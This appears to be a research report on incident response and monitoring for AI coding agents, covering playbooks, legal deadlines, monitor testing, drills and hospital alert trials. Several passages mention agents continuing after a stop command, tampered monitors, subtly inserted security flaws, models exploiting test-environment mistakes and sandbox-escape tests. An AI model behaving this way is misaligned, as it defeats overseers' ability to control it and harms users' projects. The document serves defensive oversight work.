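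CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) provides civilian federal agencies with two standard procedures, one for incidents and one for vulnerabilities, but neither is specific to AI. CISA (2025) released an AI playbook in January 2025, which covers how companies can voluntarily share information about security incidents and what the agency does with that information. This playbook would help the coding agent's company report an attack, but not stop a deletion. The White House's AI Action Plan later encouraged CISA to add AI to its incident response playbooks, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

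On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to do so. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have stopped working or been tampered with. They should save the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its environment as far as an investigation requires. Before restarting agents, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work.

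Shutting down when a monitor fails suits a risky test better than a commercial service. The coding agent has 10 harmful sessions a month, so an average hour without monitoring carries an expected loss to customers of about $7,000. If the monitor and its automatic stop would have prevented 90% of that loss, halting all of that hour's 13,900 sessions would save about 45 cents per session. Few customers would accept an interruption to save that amount. The calculation changes if someone deliberately disabled the monitor, because harmful sessions are then much more likely.

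The October practices apply to uninstructed actions by an agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions an attacker causes through malicious instructions count as instructed and fall outside the definition. The distinction helps responders decide what to repair and whom to tell. In the first few minutes, though, an engineer can see that files are disappearing but not why, so the containment steps should be the same in both cases.

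NIST is planning separate guidance along similar lines. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, and MeriTalk reports that NIST may add a part on each to SP 800-61. For the coding agent, the larger gap is in guidance on misuse and malfunction. The Coalition for Secure AI lists drift and unexpected agent behavior among its incident types, but all six of its sample playbooks concern attacks.

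Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes how the company handled alerts from its own coding agents. Anthropic used a model to check at least 10% of the edits and commands from more than 90% of its employees. The model produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false positives and summarized the remaining flags. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

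The response section of Anthropic's report contains no deadlines, named owners or fixed steps. Staff considered "a variety of factors" when deciding how much effort to spend on strange behavior. They were more likely to assign a large team to a major problem, and less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. This flexibility makes sense for research into why a model behaves oddly, because nobody can write the steps in advance. It is less suitable for responding to harm in progress. Anthropic had not evaluated how well its investigations would catch a misaligned model. The company may have internal procedures that it did not publish.

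### Legal reporting deadlines

Some incidents start a legal clock while engineers are still looking for the cause. The main AI laws set different deadlines.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026, in the original text |
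| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due on January 1, 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so providers need to check which date now applies. As of December 2026, the RAISE Act deadline did not yet apply.

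These laws probably would not cover most of the coding agent's incidents. SB 53, for example, covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so a wiped project folder would not qualify. A leak of customers' personal data is more likely to trigger older privacy laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator, and all 50 US states have their own breach laws.

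The playbook can name a few facts that require an immediate call to a lawyer, such as an injury or exposed personal data, so that an engineer doesn't have to work out which of these laws applies. It should also give the date when a lawyer last checked the deadlines because, as Nelson and colleagues note, new notification laws appear frequently.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

A fair criticism of playbooks is that a company writes them for failures it has already imagined. Nelson and colleagues accept that no one can write detailed procedures for every situation, and recommend starting with the most common incidents and the most urgent tasks. An AI agent may well do something that those procedures don't cover.

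The nuclear industry faced the same objection after Three Mile Island. Its emergency procedures had generally required operators to identify the type of accident and follow the matching instructions. The operators in 1979 misjudged what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. US regulators then required plants to rewrite their procedures around symptoms. Operators now check a few vital functions, such as stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and containing radioactive material. If one is failing, they act to restore it before they know the cause. A rule to keep emergency cooling running whenever the coolant is close to boiling works whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or a fault nobody has thought of.

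The coding agent's company can similarly write playbooks that start from data disappearing, data leaving, an agent gaining access it was not given, or an agent continuing after a command to stop. The tier 1 playbook already works this way, since the containment steps are the same whether a bad instruction, a faulty tool or an attacker caused the deletion. CISA could have used a general playbook for exposed keys without first writing one specific to GitHub.

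This approach has limits. Physics determines the short list of functions that a reactor must maintain, but nobody has an equivalent list for AI systems. Some harms also have no clear symptom. For example, an agent that adds a subtle security flaw to a thousand projects deletes nothing, sends nothing out and passes its tests. Even an obvious symptom is useful only if someone can see it, and Anthropic's contractor platforms recorded no flags for 11 months.

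Reactor operators also know that more cooling is usually safer. Stopping an AI agent is often safe, but not always, as the half-moved database shows. A company has to decide what a safe state is for each kind of work, and a general-purpose agent may do thousands of kinds.

A symptom-based procedure also does not establish when to restart. Working monitors and shutdown controls limit the damage if the fault is still there, but they do not show that it has gone. If the harm is rare, a quiet period does not show this either. A fault that causes one severe deletion a month on average has a 79% chance of causing none in a given week, even if it is unrepaired. The company would need about three months without deletions for good evidence of a repair, and few companies would leave a popular tool switched off that long.

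## How alerts and playbooks are tested before launch

The coding agent's tier 1 playbook gives an engineer 15 minutes to stop a deletion before calling for help. Before launch, the company can test whether 15 minutes is realistic and whether the page will reach the engineer at all. It can start with easy tests that involve only software and end with drills that interrupt people and services.

### Replaying past logs

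In a replay, engineers run the new monitor over stored sessions and count the alerts it would have raised. For the coding agent, the main uncertainty is whether the second model repeats the first monitor's mistakes. Together, the two would pass on about 109 sessions a month (1.2 per eight-hour shift) if it doesn't, and about 1,059 (nearly 12 per shift) if it does. Replaying one month of traffic before launch would settle the question.

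Engineers should count alerts per shift as well as per month, because a reasonable monthly average can hide shifts with far too many alerts. If alerts arrive independently at 1.2 a shift, about one shift in 120 will have five or more. If the replay contains many more such shifts, the alerts are coming in bursts, and one fault may be causing several of them.

A replay is also the easiest way to compare thresholds, since engineers can try several on the same sessions. They should choose the threshold using one month and count alerts in another, because the threshold that looks best in any one month partly reflects chance events in that month. The second month should include something unusual, such as a model release.

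Anthropic used a similar method in August 2026 to look for faults in its test environments. It ran monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems, but it found various setup mistakes that models had made use of.

A replay can use only what the software recorded. If old traces leave out the user's original request, the second model will do worse in the replay than it would in live use. The old sessions also ran without anyone stepping in, so a replay can't show how many losses a faster response would have prevented.

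### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, engineers run the monitor on live traffic and record its alerts without sending them to anyone. This lets them measure the delay between a dangerous command and the alert. A monitor that takes 40 seconds to score a session could do very well in a replay and still be too slow to stop a deletion.

Two weeks in shadow mode are enough to estimate the workload but not the detection rate. The coding agent would have about five harmful sessions in that time, and the company might never find out about the ones its monitor missed.

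Shadow mode also produces a list of sessions that an automatic stop would have interrupted. Engineers can check how many were in the middle of a delicate task, such as moving a customer's records between databases. The company needs this number to estimate how much harm a wrong stop would do.

In shadow mode, the monitor may correctly flag a session that is wiping a customer's data, but nobody receives the alert. An engineer can read the highest-scoring alerts once a day, which may protect other customers even though it is too late to help the first. Even with this daily review, the test provides no evidence about how staff will respond when real alerts interrupt them.

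### Planting known bad cases

To measure detection, engineers need sessions they know are harmful. They can create these in a test account, for example by having the agent delete a dummy database, and send them along the same path as real traffic. A planted case can be missed at any point on that path. The monitor may give it a low score, the second model may discard it, the paging service may have an old phone number, or the engineer may close it as a false alarm. The company can learn what to repair by recording how far each case got.

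Even if the company plants 60 cases and misses none, the true miss rate, m, could be above zero. The chance of catching all n planted cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, or about 5% for 60 cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Planted cases, none missed | 3/n | Exact upper bound on the miss rate |
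|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Sixty trials with no misses support a miss rate below about 5%. One miss would raise that bound to about 8%. To allow for one miss and still stay below 5%, a company would have to plan for 93 trials.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the real ones. If the 60 cases are minor variations on three deletion scripts, they may provide little more evidence than three trials, and three trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 63%. Sixty deletion cases also provide no evidence about how well the monitor catches data leaks. A company worried about five kinds of harm needs about 300 cases, 60 of each, and still won't know how its monitor handles a kind of harm it didn't think to test.

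Software can score 300 cases overnight, but engineers would need 25 hours to triage them at five minutes each. The company could run all 300 through the software and send 60 of them to engineers over several weeks, so that nobody recognizes them as a batch.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports plant test cases in screeners' everyday work using software called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and gives immediate feedback. If the screener spots the false item, they examine the bag's image again without it, in case the bag contains a real threat.

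*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed almost 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of these images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the projected images.

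Screeners found the smuggled items in 79% of covert tests, but they caught a larger share of the planted images. Some planted images look artificial, which probably makes them easier to spot. The coding agent's company should likewise expect its engineers to do somewhat worse on real incidents than on planted ones.

Scores had to be based on about 100 images per screener to roughly separate stronger screeners from weaker ones, and on about 160 to 320 to meet the usual minimum standard for decisions about individuals. If the coding agent's company plants 10 cases a month and six engineers share them, each engineer will need five years to reach 100. The company can therefore use the results to judge the whole team and its tools, but not to rank its engineers.

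The screeners' average score rose over the four years. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. A company that reuses the same 60 sessions after every release will also be unable to tell whether its staff have become more skilled or have learned to recognize the sessions, and its developers may gradually tune the monitor to those sessions.

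Planted images are also meant to keep screeners attentive, but field studies provide little evidence that they do. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes without a break instead of the usual 20. The share of planted images they caught held steady during a session when the workload was low or average, but fell when it was high. An earlier study that the paper cites found a similar pattern, with the detection rate dropping from 94% to 87% over half an hour when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. Everyone in both studies saw planted images, so neither study can show how attention would have changed without them.

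There is little evidence from other jobs. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four studies of declining attention in real monitoring work. One found no decline among 16 radar operators when researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic. Another radar study found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but operators in the two studies were looking for different things, so the simulated data may not explain the difference in results.

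In one laboratory experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people found 68% of rare targets under ordinary conditions and 76% when the researchers mixed in extra targets with feedback.

Planting cases may also make people report more targets overall, including ones that aren't there. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted cases with an Australian practice in which two people read each breast scan. Their volunteers searched simplified images, and planting tended to raise both correct detections and false alarms. It didn't convincingly improve their ability to tell targets from harmless shapes, although each experiment had only 13 people reading planted cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports on an earlier set of seven remedies for missed targets. The only one that worked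 was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

More false alarms may be acceptable in an alert queue, since a needless escalation usually does less harm than a missed break-in. But Chen and Howe raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%, and no on-call team could tolerate that many fake emergencies. A few planted cases a month are useful for measurement but probably won't keep engineers attentive if the queue is too long.

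### Talking through an alert

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an alert without touching any system. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes the company's version, called the Wheel of Misfortune. A game master announces a page, and two engineers explain what they would check and do. The game master tells them what they would see on their screens and plays the other teams they call for help. An exercise takes 30 to 60 minutes, and some teams hold one every week. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* suggests re-creating past incidents.

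For the coding agent, the game master might announce that it is 3 a.m., a customer has reported a lost database, and the second model cleared the session. The engineers may discover faults that the company can fix in an afternoon, such as a playbook that names a commander who has left the company, or two people who each think the other can make the agent read-only.

Talking through an incident can't show whether the commands work. An engineer who tells the game master "I revoke the keys" succeeds immediately, whereas CISA needed more than 48 hours to revoke its exposed cloud keys. Google says that hypothetical exercises never fully prepare anyone for on-call work. It also advises against training people only on checklists and playbooks, because an engineer who follows procedures too closely may get stuck when those procedures fail.

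### Carrying out the containment step

In a live drill, staff carry out the containment steps and time them. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, Google's reliability engineers founded the best-known program of this kind, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006. In its exercises, staff deliberately break live systems and bar key experts from helping with the repair.

*Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), an account from inside Google, describes a simulated earthquake that cut off the company's headquarters. Other offices had to take over on-call duty, but redirecting alerts to them depended on a system that the exercise had taken down. Google also had a written plan for emergency communications, but only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan and called in, and they learned that the line could hold only 40 callers.

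Some of these drills caused real outages and lost revenue. Google therefore has a technical team review every test, requires a plan for undoing it, and exempts services that it already knows would fail. A company can also begin more safely with drills on a dedicated practice service, like the Google drills that Van Winkel (2024) presented, in which the organizers break the service and the learners fix it.

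The coding agent's engineers could test first on a copy of the service and then on a small part of the live one. They would stage a deletion, wait for the pager alert, end the agent's session and revoke its keys. They should then try to use the keys, because an administration screen may list a key as revoked while another server still accepts it.

Rolling back to an earlier model version needs its own drill because many things can go wrong. The company must have the old model in storage and enough free machines to run it. The agent's tools may have changed since the old model was released, so the model may call them incorrectly. Sessions already in progress may stay on the new version until they end. The monitor's threshold may not suit the old version. After the switch, the team should run ordinary tasks and planted cases on the old version, then measure how long it takes to return to the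 new one.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that the team will respond quickly to a real incident. If the team contains a planted deletion within 15 minutes in all of 10 drills, containment could still take longer than that in up to about a quarter of real attempts. Announced drills are also too easy, because everyone is awake and waiting for the page.

Anthropic now asks outside partners to test containment before they evaluate its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The partner should have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. The partner should also check the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, a step that might have caught the error behind the July break-ins.

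### Launch criteria for the coding agent

The company should agree on its launch criteria before it sees the test results. The numbers below are examples.

| Criterion | What the company needs to see | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | No more than four pages in 99% of eight-hour shifts | Replay of a month, then two weeks in shadow mode |
| Detection | No misses in 60 varied cases of each severe harm | Planted cases that follow the whole path |
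| Ownership | A named owner and deputy for tiers 1 to 3, who have rehearsed the playbook | Tabletop exercise in the past three months |
| Time to acknowledge | The engineer or deputy answers within 10 minutes in every drill | Ten unannounced pages, three of them at night |
| Time to contain | Software pauses the session within seconds, engineers revoke its keys within 15 minutes, and the previous model is running within an hour | Live drills, judged by the slowest |
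| Records | Flags appear in the log on every platform, even with blocking switched off | One planted case per platform |

The second model would meet the workload limit at 1.2 pages a shift but not at 12. If managers can waive a criterion, the company should also decide in advance who may do so and when the waiver ends.

The check on records would have exposed the fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where one setting stopped the monitor from both blocking and recording flags. Because someone could change such a setting after launch, software should repeat the check every hour and page an engineer if the flag is missing. If the monitor misses 1% of these test cases by chance, hourly checks will cause about seven false alarms a month on each platform. Paging only after two misses in a row reduces this to about one a year.

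### Keeping alerts useful after launch

A good measure of alert quality is the share of alerts that led to action. The team should calculate it separately for each rule, since an overall average can hide several useless rules behind one good one.

The 3/n bound can help a team decide when to remove a rule. If 30 alerts in a row needed no action, the share that need action is probably below 10%. Suppose an alert costs $50 to review and acting on a real one saves $500. Reviewing these alerts is worthwhile only if at least 10% are real, so after 30 in a row without a real one, the team can move the measurement to a dashboard. An alert about a wiped database may be worth sending even if only 0.02% are real. The team would need 15,000 in a row without a real one before removing that rule, so it should improve the filter instead.

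These counts are only as accurate as the engineers' judgments. Some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags, and a team whose engineers do the same could delete its best rule. Before a team removes a rule, a second engineer should reread a random sample of the alerts that colleagues closed.

Every suppression rule needs an end date, an owner and a reason, and the software should keep counting the alerts the rule hides. If a rule hid 40 alerts a day in June and 900 a day in July, the team should find out why before renewing it.

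A new version of the agent or the judge, or an edit to either one's prompt, can invalidate earlier results. After either change, the team should rerun the planted cases and replay a recent week. When Anthropic rebuilt its review of training environments, it similarly required staff to recertify each repaired environment before using it in another training run.

New on-call engineers need practice. Google suggests copying live pages to a trainee, at first only during business hours, so that the trainee can follow an incident without being responsible for it. In some teams, the trainee later answers the pages while an experienced engineer diagnoses each problem independently and helps if necessary. Google's search team has newcomers rewrite the most outdated parts of its on-call training checklist, which keeps the checklist current and teaches them how the system works.

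### Problems that appear only in live use

Some problems will get past all of these tests. Customers give an agent tasks that no tester imagined, and an engineer may treat the two-hundredth real alert differently from a drill. Published research has the same limitation, since few of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed tested monitoring in live production.

A staged launch limits the damage from problems that testing missed. The company might release a new version of the agent to its own staff, then to 1% of sessions, then to 10%, and finally to everyone, returning to the old version if something goes wrong. Suppose the new version destroys data in one session in 10,000. A week at 1% of traffic would have a 90% chance of including at least one such session and would include about two on average, compared with about 230 in a week at full traffic.

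Small stages are much less useful for detecting very rare harm. If a new version doubled the coding agent's rate of harmful sessions to two in a million, a month at 1% of traffic would have only an 18% chance of including a harmful session. A month without one would be evidence only that the rate was below 30 in a million. The company would have to rely on planted cases to find such an increase before full release, and on its monitors and playbooks to limit the harm afterwards.

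The company should also choose the sessions for each stage at random and make sure that some come from its heaviest users, because a stage limited to volunteers with hobby projects may never test the agent with a large database. Each stage should last long enough for slow problems to appear. If bugs in the agent's code usually surface after three weeks, a one-week stage will miss most of them.

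## Whether prepared responses improve outcomes

Drills and planted cases can show whether engineers follow a playbook, but not whether following it reduces harm. The most reliable way to find out is a randomized trial, which assigns the organized response to cases by chance so that the groups are otherwise alike. Hospitals have run such trials on alerts that resemble the coding agent's. Software uses patients' records to predict who is about to become much sicker and alerts the staff, who may or may not have a set procedure to follow.

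Most of these studies compare having both an alert and a response with having neither. To isolate the value of a playbook, researchers would have to give all staff the same alerts but give only half of them the playbook. The hospital evidence about responses therefore comes mainly from comparing studies in which similar alerts led to different responses.

### One algorithm, two responses

*A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports a 2011 trial on eight general wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. Four of the wards, chosen at random, received alerts about patients likely to need intensive care. Each alert paged the charge nurse, who runs the ward. The nurse was supposed to assess the patient and phone the doctor, or call the hospital's rapid response team if the patient was already much worse. On the other four, the software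 stored the alerts without showing them to anyone.

The alerts were far more precise than those from the coding agent's monitor. About 15% of flagged patients went on to intensive care, compared with 3% of the others, and the typical alert came a day before the transfer. The threshold was also strict enough to limit expected alerts to one or two per ward per day.

Flagged patients did no better on the wards that received the alerts. On those wards, 16% went to intensive care and 11% died, compared with 14% and 10% on the other wards. Neither difference was statistically significant. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have failed because they relied on nurses to phone doctors and were not linked to a specific, effective treatment.

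The hospital then tried a stronger response with the same algorithm. In *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) enrolled 571 patients who had triggered an alert and randomly chose whether to send it to the rapid response team. The team's nurse had no other clinical duties, carried a phone for the alerts and had to respond within 20 minutes. The team used a checklist covering the patient's wishes, drugs, tests and immediate support such as oxygen.

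Even this made little difference to the main outcomes. About 18% of patients in each group went to intensive care, and 7.3% died in the alert group compared with 7.7% in the other. Patients in the alert group left the hospital a day earlier on average. The shorter stay may be real, but the trial compared seven outcomes. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 30%.

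Ward staff could call the response team for patients in either group, and they did so for 17% of the patients whose alerts were hidden. The trial therefore measured what automatic alerts added to an existing response. The alerts added fairly little activity, since the team's nurse phoned the doctor for 29% of patients in the alert group and 20% in the hidden-alert group.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

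The most favorable large study comes from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a program that raises an alert when a patient has at least an 8% chance of deteriorating within 12 hours.

These alerts, which ward staff never see, go to a specially trained nurse working remotely. The nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor may start a rescue protocol, arrange urgent palliative care or do both. The remote nurse then keeps checking the chart to make sure staff follow the program's standards. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) puts the volume at about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital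 per day.

This procedure has most of the parts of a playbook, including a trigger, an owner, a first check and an escalation route. It also protects ward staff from alert fatigue. Escobar and colleagues contrast it with another hospital's automated warning score, which ward nurses largely ignored and which did not reduce deaths.

Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. This let researchers compare 15,487 hospital stays that had an alert and a response to 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert but the program was not yet running. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, they found that the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower with the program. They estimate that it prevented about 520 deaths a year.

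The St. Louis trials do not contradict this result, because they were too small to detect an effect of that size. Detecting a 16% reduction from a death rate of 7.7% would take about 6,800 patients in each group, and Kollef's trial had about 285. The results of the larger trial, by Bailey and colleagues, are compatible with anything from a death rate about two percentage points lower to one about three points higher.

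However, the Kaiser study was not a randomized trial. The order of the hospitals was random for only the first three, and practical considerations determined the rest. The researchers also found no clear change in the treatments patients received that could explain the lower death rate. They acknowledge that a broad change in the hospitals' culture may explain it instead.

The death rate hardly changed among patients who never reached the alert threshold, which counts against that explanation, because a general improvement in care should have helped them too. But these patients were much healthier, so better care for the very sick might not have affected their death rate.

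The unadjusted figures give another reason for caution. At the last six hospitals to join, deaths among flagged patients fell from about 20% to 11% within a few months. This is a relative drop of about 45%, much larger than the 16% the researchers attribute to the program. Part of the drop may reflect a decline already under way, and part may come from incomplete follow-up, because the researchers counted patients with missing outcomes as survivors. A separate analysis that allowed for incomplete follow-up gave almost the same overall result, so missing outcomes probably explain only a small part of the benefit.

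There is also randomized evidence that a warning system can save lives. The CONCERN trial (2025) randomized hospital units in two US health systems and tested a warning score based on patterns in nurses' record-keeping. Units with the score had fewer deaths and more unplanned transfers to intensive care. Earlier treatment should produce both changes, so the number of transfers is a poor measure of success on its own.

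### Why studies without randomization look better

Several hospitals have compared patients before and after they connected alerts to a response team, and the results are usually encouraging. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital, where the death rate fell from 8.1% (173 of 2,139 patients) to 6.5% (147 of 2,263). Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, report that resuscitations at a hospital in Riyadh fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days.

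Such comparisons are vulnerable to confounding, in which something other than the alerts changes at the same time and affects the outcome. A hospital that installs a warning system may also hire nurses, train staff or admit healthier patients. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a before-and-after study, found fewer deaths after a South American hospital introduced alerts for kidney injury along with a set of recommended treatments. More of the later patients had stayed at the mildest stage of the injury, which may explain part of the drop in deaths. The program may have kept their injuries from getting worse, or they may have been less ill to begin with.

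Barnes-Jewish Hospital has evidence from both mortality trends and a trial. Kollef, Heard and colleagues (2016), in *Mortality and Length of Stay Trends*, found that deaths on eight general medicine units fell year by year through 2014, as the hospital introduced a response team and then automatic alerts. This trend alone doesn't show that the alerts helped, and in the 2013 trial patients died at nearly the same rate with and without them. The response team may have reduced deaths, which the trial couldn't test because both groups had it, or the cause may have been unrelated to the team or the alerts.

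The wider evidence on response teams is also weak. *Automated documentation of vital parameters in wards using portable stations*, a plan for a later trial, cites pooled analyses in which the teams made little or no difference to hospital deaths. The evidence in those analyses was of low or very low quality.

AI companies will face the same problem when they judge their own playbooks. If the coding agent's company introduces a playbook in March and a safer model in April, a drop in database deletions by June could come from either one. To help separate the two effects, the company could use the Kaiser design, introducing the playbook to one group of customers at a time, in random order, while giving every group the same model updates.

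### Kidney alerts with increasingly specific advice

A series of trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, comes closer to testing what an alert should tell people to do. The condition often goes unnoticed because it causes no symptoms at first. Researchers first tested alerts that gave little guidance, then added more specific advice.

*A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes the trial with the least specific advice, a US study that paged doctors and pharmacists about patients with acute kidney injury and pointed them to a website with treatment guidelines. Staff did not visit the website more often, and the patients did no better.

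*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) used a pop-up that appeared whenever a clinician opened the patient's record. The pop-up offered a list of tests to order, but staff training did not include recommended treatments. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) later studied alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys.

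Other trials paired alerts with a fuller response. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the alert with a bundle of recommended care. In the KAT-AKI trial, reported in *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu and colleagues, 2024), experts wrote advice for each patient and sent it through the electronic record. Healio's *Kidney care recommendations not alerts increased best practices for hospitalized adults* (2024) identifies the experts as a physician and a pharmacist. The most intensive response was a visit from a kidney specialist within six hours. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) tested this on patients whom software had identified as at risk before any injury appeared.

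| Trial | What clinicians received | Patients | Effect on care | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trial in the narrative review | A page with a link to guidelines | 2,393 | None | None |
| Wilson and colleagues (2021) | A pop-up with optional test orders | 6,030 | Slightly more tests and fluids | None overall, more deaths at two hospitals |
| Wilson and colleagues (2023) | An alert about harmful drugs | More than 5,000 | More of the drugs stopped | Better in one subgroup |
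| Li and colleagues | An alert and a care bundle | 2,208 | More treatment and diagnosis | None |
| Aklilu and colleagues | Advice written for each patient | 4,003 | More of the advised care given | None |
| Churpek and colleagues | A specialist's visit | 180 | Advice followed less often than in usual care | None |

The figures for the 2023 trial come from Zoler's conference report, *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence, since researchers who examine enough subgroups will probably find a benefit in one of them by chance.

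More specific advice generally changed what clinicians did, which supports part of the case for playbooks. MedPath's *Can a Kidney Action Team Improve Patient Outcomes* reports that when clinicians in the KAT-AKI trial received recommendations, they followed 34% of them, while patients in usual care got 24% of the same kinds of care. But 19.8% of the patients whose clinicians received recommendations got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 18.4% of those in usual care. If the groups were of equal size, a true reduction of much more than one percentage point is unlikely.

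Pooled evidence is slightly more favorable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but the kidney injury was less likely to progress. Patients also had more dialysis with alerts, which could mean that doctors caught serious cases or that they treated some patients unnecessarily.

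An alert can also do harm. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the 2021 trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% in usual care. The researchers had planned to analyze each hospital separately and decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results, so the difference may be partly chance. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson asked whether doctors gave too much fluid or got distracted, and said there was no one clear culprit.

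### Following advice and benefiting from it

In the earlier formula for an alert's value, e was the chance that a response prevents the loss. It equals the chance that someone takes the intended action multiplied by the chance that the action, once taken, prevents the loss.

KAT-AKI raised the share of recommended care that patients received by 10 percentage points. If following all the recommendations would prevent a quarter of bad outcomes, and partial compliance brings a proportional benefit, the extra compliance would prevent only 2.5% of bad outcomes, reducing the rate from 18.4% to about 17.9%. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients in each group to detect that change reliably. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the advice was sound, although it is good evidence that sending it did not help much.

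Churpek's trial had a similar problem. Doctors followed specialists' advice less often when a prediction prompted it than in usual care, where patients saw a specialist only if their kidneys had already begun to fail. The doctors may have seen less reason to act on a prediction than on an injury they could measure. With 180 patients, the trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, such as a 62% reduction in moderate or severe kidney injury.

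For the coding agent, suppose pausing a session prevents 90% of the loss from a deletion. If software pauses every correctly flagged session, e is 0.9. If the company instead sends users a warning that recommends pausing, and 10% of them pause in time, e is 0.09. A better-written warning might raise that to 0.15, but automatic pausing would still prevent six times as much loss. This is a reason to measure how often staff or users carry out each step of a playbook before improving its instructions.

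Hospitals have also tried removing the human delay before a response. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* reports that automatic activation at a hospital in Seoul significantly shortened the time between a patient's first abnormal signs and the call to the emergency team. Automatic activation was also associated with better patient outcomes, but these could have had other causes. The finding of faster calls is more secure because it follows directly from how the system works.

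### Google's threefold claim

Software engineers often cite a much larger benefit from playbooks. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* states that preparing a playbook improves the average time to repair a fault about threefold compared with improvising. The passage presents this as the company's experience and does not give the number of incidents, a comparison group or the method used to measure repair times.

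Playbooks plausibly shorten repairs because an engineer who has one does not have to search for the right dashboard, find out who owns a service or work out a safe order of steps during an incident. But a comparison of repair times could favor playbooks even if they had no effect. Suppose familiar faults take 20 minutes to repair and unfamiliar ones take 60, with or without a playbook. If engineers write playbooks for only the familiar faults, incidents with a playbook will take a third as long to repair as those without.

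A real threefold improvement in repair time would be easy to confirm. Repair times vary widely, so suppose one repair in six takes more than 2.7 times as long as the typical one. A company that randomly assigned practice incidents to engineers with and without a playbook would then need only about 13 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 315 in each group. The incidents would have to be independent, and no engineer should see the same fault twice.

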